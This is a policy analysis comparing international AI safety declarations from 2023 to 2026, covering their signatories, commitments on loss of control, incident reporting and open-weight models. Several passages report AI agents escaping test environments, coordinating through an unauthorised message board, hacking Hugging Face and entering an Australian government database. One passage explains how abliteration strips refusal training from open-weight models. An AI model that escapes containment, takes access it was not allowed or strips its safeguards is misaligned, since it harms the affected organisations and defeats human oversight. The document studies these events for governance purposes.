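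Delangue's scepticism deserves attention because his own company, Hugging Face, had been a target. He told the Security Council that humanlike descriptions of AI and science-fiction imagery could increase public fear, and that such stories should not drive decisions. Hugging Face benefits commercially from openness, which may influence his view of the remedy. His point about language is still a fair warning to drafters, because "superintelligence" is more likely than "unauthorised access" to make readers think of films.

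Some scepticism is less careful. The Star's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) reported that many people in the technology industry and the US government considered such worries unwarranted and harmful to innovation. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. But his administration has restricted frontier models, which it would have little reason to do if they were harmless.

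Governments can name loss of control as a risk without settling any of these disputes. Bengio told the Council that the agents' behaviour was well documented and that independent experts had validated it. The incidents were not loss of control in the strict sense, but they show how a more capable system might reach it. Unlike a sentence about AGI, a sentence about keeping AI under human control does not depend on a forecast, because it responds to failures that have already happened.

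### Whether alarm helps the largest companies

Before the Bletchley summit, critics had warned that talk of catastrophe could serve the companies that build frontier AI and distract from present harms. The Security Council meeting gave them new evidence. The heads of two leading developers addressed a room of foreign ministers, and Amodei said in his speech that Anthropic had "the best track record in the industry" for preventing these risks. Common testing standards could also favour large companies, which can more easily bear the cost of compliance. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt.

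Other events of 2026 do not fit this explanation well. Commercial interest does not explain why Bengio, who does not work for the companies, described the dangers as "real and imminent" and asked for licences they had not requested. Government attention to powerful models also did not always help the developers. Export controls cost Anthropic weeks of sales of two of its strongest models. It is not clear that the company's warnings contributed to those controls, but advertising dangerous capabilities does make such controls more likely.

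The incumbency argument is more useful for choosing a remedy than for deciding which risks to name. A licence with a high fixed fee would protect large developers from smaller rivals, while a rule that applies only to the few most capable models would fall mainly on the large developers. Drafters worried about helping incumbents can therefore name loss of control and say that the heaviest duties belong to the companies with the most capable models.

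### Whether the words would cost signatures

Drafters may leave out AGI in the hope of keeping US support, but the evidence that this works is weak. The Call does not use the term, and the United States still did not sign it. It had also refused to sign the Paris statement, which did not mention frontier AI. It did not endorse the A Coruña text either, but wider diplomatic disputes may explain that better than the mention of AGI.

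American officials have objected more consistently to international institutions, which both the Paris statement and the Call supported. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but that text left out both institutions and risks. The endorsement therefore does not show whether the United States would sign a text that named AGI and left enforcement to national governments.

The words could still provoke resistance indirectly. Once governments agree that a technology threatens everyone and that no country can contain it, some form of international control becomes hard to refuse. Bengio told the Council that the threat was one that "none can contain alone". An administration that has already rejected international control has a reason to resist that description of the threat. "Loss of control" gives it the same reason to object, so drafters would gain little by removing one term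 and keeping the other.

### Naming a capability instead

The Future of Life Institute thought the leaders in New York had not gone far enough. In Aguirre (2026), *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, put "superintelligence" in his headline, although the Call's signatories had not used the word. He welcomed their concern but wanted every country to adopt four measures at once:

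- licences that require companies to guarantee, before development and again before release, that a system is safe and controllable
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- exclusion from national markets for companies that do not meet basic safety requirements

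Unlike the Call's demand for testing before release, a licence before development would cover the period when several of the summer's incidents occurred. But if Bengio is right that no company has a convincing technical solution, none could honestly give the guarantee, and licensing would amount to a ban on frontier development. Aguirre may accept that result, but most of the Call's signatories probably would not.

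Market exclusion is the easiest measure that countries without a frontier developer could use. Germany and Canada do not need Washington's permission to keep a product out of their markets, and the EU's market is large enough for American companies to care about. But exclusion would deprive a country's hospitals and businesses of the excluded models, and it would not protect the country from an agent that escapes from a laboratory abroad.

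Aguirre's third measure names a capability, and Britain has since done the same. In his statement of 30 November, Burnham called recursive self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point" because people might not understand the resulting systems or be able to guarantee control of them. Recursive self-improvement is a more precise term than AGI, since governments can ask how much of a company's research its own models carry out and whether people still review the work.

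Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it. Burnham did not propose a halt. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

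The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so either could block the compact. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), a commentary from the think tank Chatham House, concludes that Britain needs the support of both to secure global guardrails against loss of control. None of the four guardrails requires a new international institution. If Washington rejects them anyway, it will be objecting to any shared limits on frontier AI, and different wording will not overcome that objection.

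## The Paris Call, November 2026: misuse, incidents and company duties

On 9 November 2026, three weeks before Burnham proposed his compact, President Macron chaired a meeting of governments and AI companies on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc reported that about 50 people took part in Paris or by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a text of about 870 words on frontier models. Company executives and heads of government signed the same text, whereas in Seoul they had endorsed separate documents.

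### Two lists of signatories

Official pages name different signatories because the list changed while governments were publishing it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and says the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated". The copy the Dutch government posted the next morning lists nine countries and nine companies.

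| | Canadian page, 9 November | Dutch page, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

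The Dutch list is the more reliable record of who had signed by 10 November. Stanciuc still gave six countries and ten companies that evening, so early press reports probably relied on the first list. The Dutch page dates every signature to 9 November, but Britain's account of that day, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions only that Burnham joined the call and offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute, not that Britain signed. An EFE report in ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), counted eight countries at the meeting. If one of those was the United States, at least two of the nine countries that signed did so without taking part. The Dutch page does not explain why Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, was removed from the list when Japan was added.

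The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Five of the nine governments that signed had already signed the Call for Control at its launch in September. The other four were France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Five of the nine companies that signed had made the Seoul safety commitments. The other 15 Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese companies, did not sign the Paris Call.

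### Common tests

The signatories' first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on dangerous misuse, "including in the cyber and CBRN domains", and on risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". This covers more than the ministers' list in Seoul, which left out cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. No general summit declaration had used the phrase "loss of control".

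Two laboratories can test for the same danger with different tasks and put different amounts of effort into drawing out what a model can do. A government that reads both results cannot tell which model is more dangerous. The signatories therefore agree to publish their findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. It could hold benchmarks, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They also want an existing international network on AI measurement to help countries in different regions use the methods. They do not say who will run or pay for the repository, or when it will open.

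The Paris Call is weak on verification. The French and Dutch copies list it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy does not, and the word does not appear in the commitments.

### What companies promised

The second and longest commitment is on responsibility. All the signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is the firmest wording in the Call, but its force depends on national law, because a company has nothing to comply with where no authority has set or recognised a standard.

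Developers of frontier models also commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They promise to support independent testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". A company that lets few outsiders test its models could cite that as its existing practice.

The most useful new duty is to have mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". This fills a gap in the Call for Control, because such a mechanism could stop a model before it reaches pre-release testing. However, the developers promise only to have the mechanism and do not say what would make them use it.

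The Call does not define "frontier", so it is also unclear how many of the companies these duties cover. Black Forest Labs makes image models, Synthesia makes video tools, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have built. Such companies could sign the whole text and conclude that the developers' section does not apply to them.

Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for "large-scale damages", including damage across borders. One stated purpose is to give AI companies legal certainty. The clause offers little to a person wrongly refused a loan, because that harm is not large-scale.

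According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth. Stanciuc also pointed out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The criticism is accurate, since the signatories set no threshold, deadline or penalty. A voluntary text can still state a limit, but the signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork without repeating the companies' promise to hold back models whose risks exceed the companies' own thresholds.

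Macron came closest to a reply on the day of the meeting, when he described his aim as progress for everyone with security "guaranteed by the commitment of each". The companies' record since Seoul, including Mistral's failure to publish its framework on time, gives reason to doubt that such commitments are enough. Not all safety groups shared CeSIA's view, however. SaferAI, whose researchers had given the companies' frameworks low marks, supported the Call. So did Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero, although Bengio had called for licensing at the Security Council.

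### Reporting incidents

The third commitment, on information sharing and early warning, would have to handle incidents like two that occurred in 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. The UN's scientific panel described the incident in a brief cited by the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call, but Australia did not.

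For a reporting system to work, the developer must first notice an incident and classify it in terms that others share. The developer must then tell the owner of the affected computers and its own government, which can warn other governments. Rival developers also need to know, so that they can check their own agents for the same fault. The signatories mention reports from companies to governments, between governments, and between companies. They also want to share "material precursor signals of serious harm". An example would be an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. Investigators can learn from such near misses before anyone is hurt.

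The signatories' actual commitments are much weaker. They "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They do not define a serious incident or say how quickly a company must report one. If an American company's agent entered another Australian database, the company would have no clear duty under the Call to tell Australia.

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about incidents, since reporting them can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules. Confidential reporting makes disclosure less risky for companies, but the public may never learn what happened. The governments' clearest promise in this part of the Call is to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, free from "legal or professional retaliation". The promise covers concerns about "systemic risks", a term with several meanings. A narrow reading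 would exclude an employee who discovers that a model rejects job applicants from one ethnic group.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has a model's parameters can undo much of that training through a technique called abliteration, which the Call names. They compare the model's internal activity when it refuses requests with its activity when it complies, find a pattern associated with refusal, and alter the parameters to suppress that pattern. The altered model keeps most of its other abilities, and the change takes far less computing power than training a model. A company can prevent this editing by keeping its model's parameters private, although users may still trick the model with carefully written prompts.

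Critics of open-weight release argue that safeguards do not protect against misuse if users can remove them, and that the developer cannot monitor how people use the copies. Supporters reply that outside researchers need the parameters to study how models work and where they fail, and that a hospital or ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

In the Call, developers acknowledge the risk from removed safeguards, "including abliteration", and the importance of dealing with it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development". This compromise allowed Mistral and Hugging Face to sign the same text as Anthropic, which keeps its models' parameters private. But the developers only "acknowledge" the problem and do not promise to do anything before they publish a model's parameters.

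The shutdown clause also accommodates open models, though less conspicuously. Developers must be able to stop operations "within their control", which excludes every copy that someone else has downloaded. This is realistic, since no developer could guarantee that those copies would be switched off, but it means that the Call's strongest safety measure does not work on models whose parameters are public.

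A future declaration could ask developers to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed before they release it, because attackers can use it in that form. If the model still gives attackers little help, it would be reasonable to publish. This test would not ban open models or treat them all as safe. It would need support from developers that stayed out of the Paris Call, including Meta and the Chinese companies.

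### How France's subject changed

France had hosted the AI Action Summit 21 months earlier. The columnist Parmy Olson wrote at the time that readers of the summit's statement "had to squint to find anything safety related".

| Subject | Statement of February 2025 | Paris Call of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and CBRN weapons | Not mentioned | A focus of common evaluation |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A focus of common evaluation; shutdown mechanisms |
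| Discrimination, bias, privacy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Work | Observatories on AI and jobs | Not mentioned, except for whistleblowers |
| Energy and climate | An observatory on AI's energy use | Not mentioned |
| Access | A platform for public-interest AI | AI "widely available to all"; evaluation methods for more regions |
| Signatories | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Nine countries and nine companies |

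The Call doesn't mention human rights or the natural environment. It uses the word "environment" once, in a phrase about conditions "conducive to research, innovation" and adoption. Critics who wanted the first text to cover severe risks found them in the second, but neither text addresses bias or privacy.

The change took several months. At the G7 summit that France hosted in 2026, Macron urged wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. The incidents followed that summer. France chaired the Security Council's meeting in September, and on 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) reported that this put AI on a level with nuclear weapons and space.

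The incidents are the most plausible cause of the change, because an agent that had broken into a company with French founders was hard to dismiss as science fiction. But Macron's interest in regulation predated the July attack, so the incidents probably strengthened a shift that had already begun. France's domestic record was weaker. Loupia also reported that companies' security obligations depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

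France still has commercial aims. The signatories say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and they justify independent evaluation partly on the grounds that it will "enable wider adoption of AI". The Call serves France's aims if customers buy more AI from companies whose models have passed credible tests.

France also dealt with at least one present harm separately. The day after the Call, the Élysée published its *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), on safer AI for children. Macron wanted to ban AI that puts children at risk, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Dividing subjects between texts lets each be more specific. Children benefit from having their own charter, but a worker dismissed by an algorithm would need another text.

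### The case for a security focus

Governments that disagree about free speech or welfare software all lose if criminals can make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, so a text on those dangers serves an interest they already have. Britain's behaviour fits this argument, since it refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025 partly over national security but signed the Call, France's text about security. The American response is evidence against the argument. The United States did not sign the Call, even though it leaves out inclusion and climate, the subjects that had reportedly put the country off in 2025.

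Many security threats can also be tested for. An evaluator can ask a model to break into a copy of a computer network and count how often it succeeds, and another country can repeat the test. This is a good reason to include cyberattacks, but it does not justify leaving out discrimination, which a tester can measure by sending a hiring system two identical applications under different names and comparing the results. Loss of control, which the Call includes, is harder to test for than either because a model may behave differently outside the laboratory.

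The argument from duty is stronger. Protecting people from attack is a basic function of the state, and citizens cannot do it for themselves. A rejected job applicant may have a court or regulator to turn to, but nobody can sue an unidentified attacker for damage to a hospital's computers. Intelligence agencies also know things about weapons and hostile groups that AI companies do not, so a company may need a government's help even to design a realistic test. Britain, for example, offered its institute's expertise.

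### What a security focus costs

Secrecy is the most immediate drawback. The signatories agree to publish only their "non-sensitive" findings and do not say who decides what is sensitive. Evaluators are right to withhold details of how a model helped them make a toxin. But the same label could hide that a company tested badly, or released a model after a worrying result. A government could reduce this problem by publishing the overall result without the method, and by letting vetted outsiders see both, but the Call does not require either step.

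The Call also leaves out rights and fairness, which are easy to overlook in a security text, though France could have added a sentence on them to a document of 870 words. When companies warn each other or a government about misuse under the Call, they may pass on what users typed, yet the text does not mention users' privacy. The four civil-society bodies on the Canadian list work on AI safety or foreign policy, and none is a trade union or a human rights organisation, which might have asked for privacy protection.

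Security language can also increase rivalry, because "security" covers both making AI safe and using it against an enemy. Three days after the Call, two of its signatories, Britain and Norway, agreed to share methods for testing advanced AI and to explore "AI-enabled defence capabilities" together. Both commitments appear in one statement, published by the Cabinet Office, that creates no legal obligations. Allies can properly do both, but a Chinese official reading the statement could reasonably wonder which kind of security a new exchange of test results will serve, and might keep China's own results secret. Drafters can limit this effect by naming the shared danger, such as an escaped agent or a criminal with a pathogen, instead of writing about security in general.

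### Washington and Beijing agree on incidents

The United States and China have tried a narrow agreement of this kind. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives these terms for the Chinese side and puts the next round of the dialogue in November, while Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* quotes the White House version as "by November". Before the summit, economic officials from the two countries had met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

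The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. Wu described the one-page Chinese statement as light on details, and the reported terms do not define an incident or oblige either government to use the AI channel. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whereas Xinhua writes only of artificial intelligence.

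The timing makes the agreement a useful test of whether narrow security items succeed where broader texts fail. Neither country had signed the Call for Control on 21 September, and the White House announced the channel with China two days after its science adviser rejected global governance at the Security Council. The leaders agreed that each should be able to contact the other when something goes wrong, even though they still differed about the danger. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

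However, the agreement also differed from the multilateral texts in that it created no institution, gave third countries no say, and came in a package with tariff cuts and a longer trade truce. It also required very little, since a channel takes almost no effort until one side has to admit an embarrassing failure. Neither country signed the Paris Call, which is also narrow, though both had endorsed the broad and vague declaration in New Delhi.

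A narrow subject therefore seems to help the United States and China agree, but mainly when they deal with each other directly. Their November 2024 affirmation on nuclear weapons was also bilateral. A host that wants both countries to endorse a wider declaration could start with what they have already accepted bilaterally, and ask other governments to set up their own incident channels. Australia, which had an American company's agent in its health database, would have found such a channel with the United States more useful than another statement of concern.

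## The declarations compared: coverage, signatures and effects

A narrow subject helped the United States and China agree on an incident channel in September 2026. But three years earlier, both had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which covers more issues than any of the five main texts that followed. Testing whether broader declarations attract fewer signatories requires comparing how many issues each text covers, what its signatories promised, and who had the chance to sign.

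### Ten issues in six texts

The table uses the copies published by the UK government, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the Council of the European Union, the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the President of the Republic of Finland and the Dutch government. It marks an issue as "absent" if the signatories do not name it, "mentioned" if they only name it, express concern about it or note someone else's work on it, and "committed" if they undertake or announce action of their own, however vague. A promise to address AI risks in general does not count as a commitment on every issue, so rights are only "mentioned" at Bletchley.

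| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and rights | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Disinformation | Mentioned | Absent | Committed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Work | Mentioned | Mentioned | Committed | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
| AI's environmental cost | Absent | Mentioned | Committed | Mentioned | Absent | Absent |
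| Access for poorer countries | Mentioned | Committed | Committed | Mentioned | Committed | Mentioned |
| Cyberattacks | Committed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Committed |
| CBRN weapons | Committed | Committed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Committed |
| Military use | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Committed | Committed | Absent | Absent | Committed | Committed |
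| AGI by name | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Countries endorsing (latest count) | 29 | 27 | 61 | 90 | 21 | 9 |
| United States endorsed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| China endorsed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

In the CBRN row, the Bletchley Declaration names only biotechnology, the Seoul Ministerial Statement names only chemical and biological weapons, and the Paris Call covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

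Access is the only issue that appears in every text. No group of signatories made a specific commitment on discrimination or rights, and the three 2026 texts mention neither.

Two cells are hard to mark. One is access in the New Delhi declaration. India made access the summit's main subject, but the cell is marked "mentioned" because the signatories only "recognize the importance" of affordable AI resources and "take note of" a voluntary charter. They end by saying that they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations", which doesn't assign anyone a task. A more generous reader could mark the cell "committed", which would make it the declaration's only commitment.

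The other difficult cell is loss of control in the Call for Control. Its signatories mostly demand action from companies, governments and UN members rather than promising to act themselves. However, nearly all of them lead or represent governments that belong to the UN, and they write that "we must address these risks and strengthen oversight". The cell is therefore marked "committed", as is the cell for access, for the same reason. A stricter reader could mark both as "mentioned". The Call would then contain no commitments, like the New Delhi declaration, which has more than four times as many signatories.

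### Does more content cost signatures?

Across the six texts, there is almost no rank correlation between the number of issues covered and the number of countries endorsing. Ranking the texts by number of commitments instead gives much the same result. The Paris statement of 2025 has the most commitments and the second-longest list of countries. Six texts are too few for a proper statistical test, but they offer no support for the claim that every extra subject reduces the number of signatures.

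The claim is better supported when limited to severe risks. The four texts with a commitment on loss of control have 9 to 29 national signatories each, while the two without such a commitment have 61 and 90.

Both the United States and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "catastrophic" harm, which complicates even this version of the argument. Saudi Arabia also accepted the declaration's sentence on human rights, bias and privacy. Cautious verbs probably helped secure their support, but the Paris Call uses them too, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

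The number of countries invited explains much of the difference in totals. Britain kept its summit small. Only 28 countries were represented at Bletchley, and all of them endorsed the declaration, so it could not have had 61 signatories on the day, whatever it covered. Paris had participants from more than 100 countries, so its rate of agreement was lower despite the longer list. The Paris Call came from a meeting of about 50 people.

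The Call for Control is better evidence that mentioning severe risks deters countries from signing, because leaders of any country could join it and only 21 countries had done so by the day after its launch. But Norway and Finland launched it during a busy week of diplomacy, so some governments may not have had time to consider it. Others may have objected to the proposed international institution rather than to the mention of control.

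The hosts also had different aims. India prioritised broad participation over firm wording and removed almost everything a government might refuse to sign. Britain wanted the main AI powers to recognise a specific danger, and a few dozen signatures were enough for that.

The change of government in Washington best explains the American record. The Biden administration endorsed both texts it was offered. The Trump administration has endorsed one of the four since, and that one contains no commitments. The change of government does not explain China's choices. China endorsed a text on frontier risks in 2023 but not the more specific one in Seoul, then endorsed the two broad declarations but neither of the later texts on control.

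A G20 statement shows that the current American administration will accept substantive wording it agrees with. The United States hosted the group's innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1–2 September 2026. They reached consensus on a text covering six subjects, including "pro-innovation policy frameworks", workforce training and intellectual property, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Jiji Press reported in *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* that the ministers called on countries to refrain from regulations that would hinder innovation.

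That is a definite position on a disputed question, but China did not block it. Its vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that China wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). The wording left room for governments with different views to agree. The G20 ministers wrote that technologies bring growth "when deployed in a secure and reliable manner" and accepted "risk-based approaches", so a government that regulates AI could interpret the text as consistent with its own policy.

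The group's finance ministers had more trouble agreeing. China accepted only part of their statement because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). China is at the centre of the dispute over trade imbalances, so it had reason to see those passages as criticism of its own policies.

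A government therefore seems to withhold its signature when it thinks the text criticises it or asks it to give something up. The number of subjects covered matters much less. A sentence on bias would probably deter few governments from signing, as at Bletchley. A ban on police use of facial recognition could deter far more, because some governments would have to stop doing something they value.

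### What wording can change

Researchers have found it easier to measure whether companies keep voluntary AI promises than whether the promises change anything. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises to the Biden administration. On average, the companies earned about half of the possible points. They did particularly badly on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where 11 scored zero.

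The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. The study also had no comparison group of similar companies that had promised nothing, so a company with a high score might have behaved the same way without its promises to the White House, just as some developers had published safety frameworks before they promised to in Seoul.

Environmental diplomacy has a longer record of non-binding agreements than AI diplomacy. In *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006), Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad compared voluntary and binding agreements through case studies, including one on pollution in the north-east Atlantic. They found that governments agreed on ambitious goals more easily in voluntary texts, mainly because these were more flexible about who took part and which sectors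 they covered. Ambitious voluntary texts could also put pressure on reluctant governments in later treaty talks, but only when the subject was politically prominent and governments broadly agreed about the risk.

Treaties were generally better than voluntary agreements at changing behaviour. Governments prepared treaties more thoroughly and often included strong compliance checks in them. However, Skjærseth and colleagues noted that governments could build such checks into voluntary agreements too.

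In 1987, ministers from the North Sea countries agreed, without a treaty, to cut the phosphorus and nitrogen reaching vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. Most countries roughly met the target for phosphorus but missed it for nitrogen, much of which comes from farms. Because the declaration set a numerical target and a deadline, readers could see where governments had failed.

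The AI texts lack that combination of a number, a date and a review. The Seoul ministers set a date for proposals on thresholds but did not specify a measurable result, and no proposals followed. The conditions for putting pressure on reluctant governments are only partly present. AI had become politically prominent by late 2026, but the US government still rejected the Call signatories' shared view of the danger. The comparison is also limited because a few neighbouring countries can measure pollution in a shared sea more easily than the world can inspect a private laboratory.

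A later decision can be traced to a declaration's wording if it uses that wording and has no simpler explanation. The best example is cooperation between safety institutes. In Seoul, leaders promised to promote it by "nurturing networks between these organizations", according to the text held by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The institutes launched an international network that November. It appears in the Paris Call, under a later name, as a body that can help countries compare evaluations. The institutes might have formed a network anyway, since Britain and the United States had agreed to test models together a month before Seoul, but the leaders' wording gave them a clear mandate.

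Bletchley had larger effects, though fewer of them came from the declaration's wording. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government listed the International AI Safety Report and Britain's safety institute among the results of its summit work. The declaration includes a promise to support a research network but does not mention the institute. Britain could have created the institute without other countries' signatures, although the summit gave it a reason to act quickly.

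That institute has since influenced British diplomacy. On 29 November 2026 it warned Burnham in a letter that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The next day Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee when he set out his four guardrails, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He credited Sunak with creating "a global asset".

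Other apparent effects are weaker. The Paris signatories renewed a commitment to start a UN dialogue and scientific panel, and both now exist, but governments had already agreed to them in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. Bletchley's sentence on bias and privacy did not lead to a joint programme. Wording seems to have mattered most when a body with staff and money could act on it, which may be why promises on testing led to more action than those on fairness.

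### One text, a narrow text or several

A single comprehensive text lets every government see its own priorities next to everyone else's. It also allows bargains, since a country with no frontier developer may support limits on dangerous models if the same text offers it expertise or computing power. Such a text can be short. The Bletchley Declaration covers seven of the ten issues in about 1,100 words and still includes commitments on severe risks.

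The most reluctant government can determine how strong every paragraph is. The New Delhi declaration covered only three of the ten issues and made no commitments on any of them, so a host may end up with weak wording even after cutting most of the difficult subjects. A comprehensive text is most useful when its host is willing to lose a few signatures to keep specific wording.

Negotiators have more time for definitions and procedures when a text covers only a few severe risks. The Paris Call goes further than Bletchley on evaluation and shutdown mechanisms. Outsiders can also judge it more easily, because its signatories have fewer promises to keep. But a narrow text can crowd out other issues if it is the only one leaders discuss that year. Neither of the autumn 2026 texts covers rights, work or environmental harm.

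Governments can instead negotiate several texts with different signatories, as they did with the sustainability agreement in Paris and at the military summits. Skjærseth and colleagues found that voluntary texts could be ambitious mainly because participation was flexible, which supports this approach.

This design works badly for issues without a powerful sponsor. No host has offered a separate text on welfare software or predictive policing. Governments can also sign the agreements that suit them and avoid the rest, and ministries with small staffs may struggle to follow several negotiations at once. A short common text could reduce these problems by listing the main groups of harm and assigning each to an agreement or body. That is more useful than a list of concerns, as long as the body exists and has accepted the task.

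### Geneva: two priorities and room for named harms

The Geneva summit of June 2027 has the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The summit's two priorities are prosperity for all and reliable, responsible AI. These are broad enough to cover all ten issues, so the hosts appear to be preparing a comprehensive text.

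The main risk is that a future declaration will, like New Delhi's, refer to "trust" instead of naming any particular harm. The phrase "reliable and responsible" could cover an agent that escapes its test environment or software that rejects applicants of one ethnic group, but a reader would not know whether the signatories meant either. The declaration could avoid this ambiguity with one sentence naming loss of control and weapons, and another naming discrimination and surveillance. Bletchley's signatories accepted general wording on most of these subjects in 2023, although surveillance would be new and harder for some governments to accept.

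Switzerland could leave the detail to separate agreements. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is directing preparations for the summit and is also due to help develop initiatives that come out of it. Companies could promise independent tests in one such initiative, and willing governments could agree on incident reports in another. The declaration would then only need to name the harms and refer to these agreements.

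The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on the summit and has said that sponsors must not influence the agenda or the political results. That answers part of the complaint about company influence at Bletchley, but Switzerland would have to arrange separately for trade unions and rights groups to take part in the drafting.

### Manchester: consensus or a willing group

Britain's plan for the G20 is narrower. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards" on frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. President Trump had rejected global regulation at the same assembly a few hours earlier.

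Three of the four guardrails in Burnham's proposed compact deal with control, openness about risks and independent checks by experts. The fourth, that AI should be a force for good, is much broader. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham has since suggested that the experts could be "embedded within the AI labs". The Prime Minister's Office did not include this suggestion in its summary. Embedding experts would make the checks more effective, because outsiders could see a problem during training. American companies would probably find this proposal the hardest to accept.

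Because the G20 works by consensus, the compact needs both American and Chinese support. Burnham has tried to use language familiar to Washington, describing his principles as the start of a conversation about "guardrails, to use President Trump's phrase". But the G20's innovation ministers have just warned against rules that hinder innovation. Britain would have to present independent checks as compatible with that position, for instance by arguing that businesses adopt AI faster when someone they trust has tested it.

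If consensus fails, Britain could proceed with fewer countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes a possible "coalition of the willing" and says internal disagreements and a tight timetable make global agreement difficult. A willing group could set a date for incident reports and publish who met it, which would give the compact the kind of review the AI texts have lacked. If neither the United States nor China joined, the group would lose the main benefit of using the G20. The environmental research suggests such a group can still influence countries outside it, but probably not while Washington disputes the risk.

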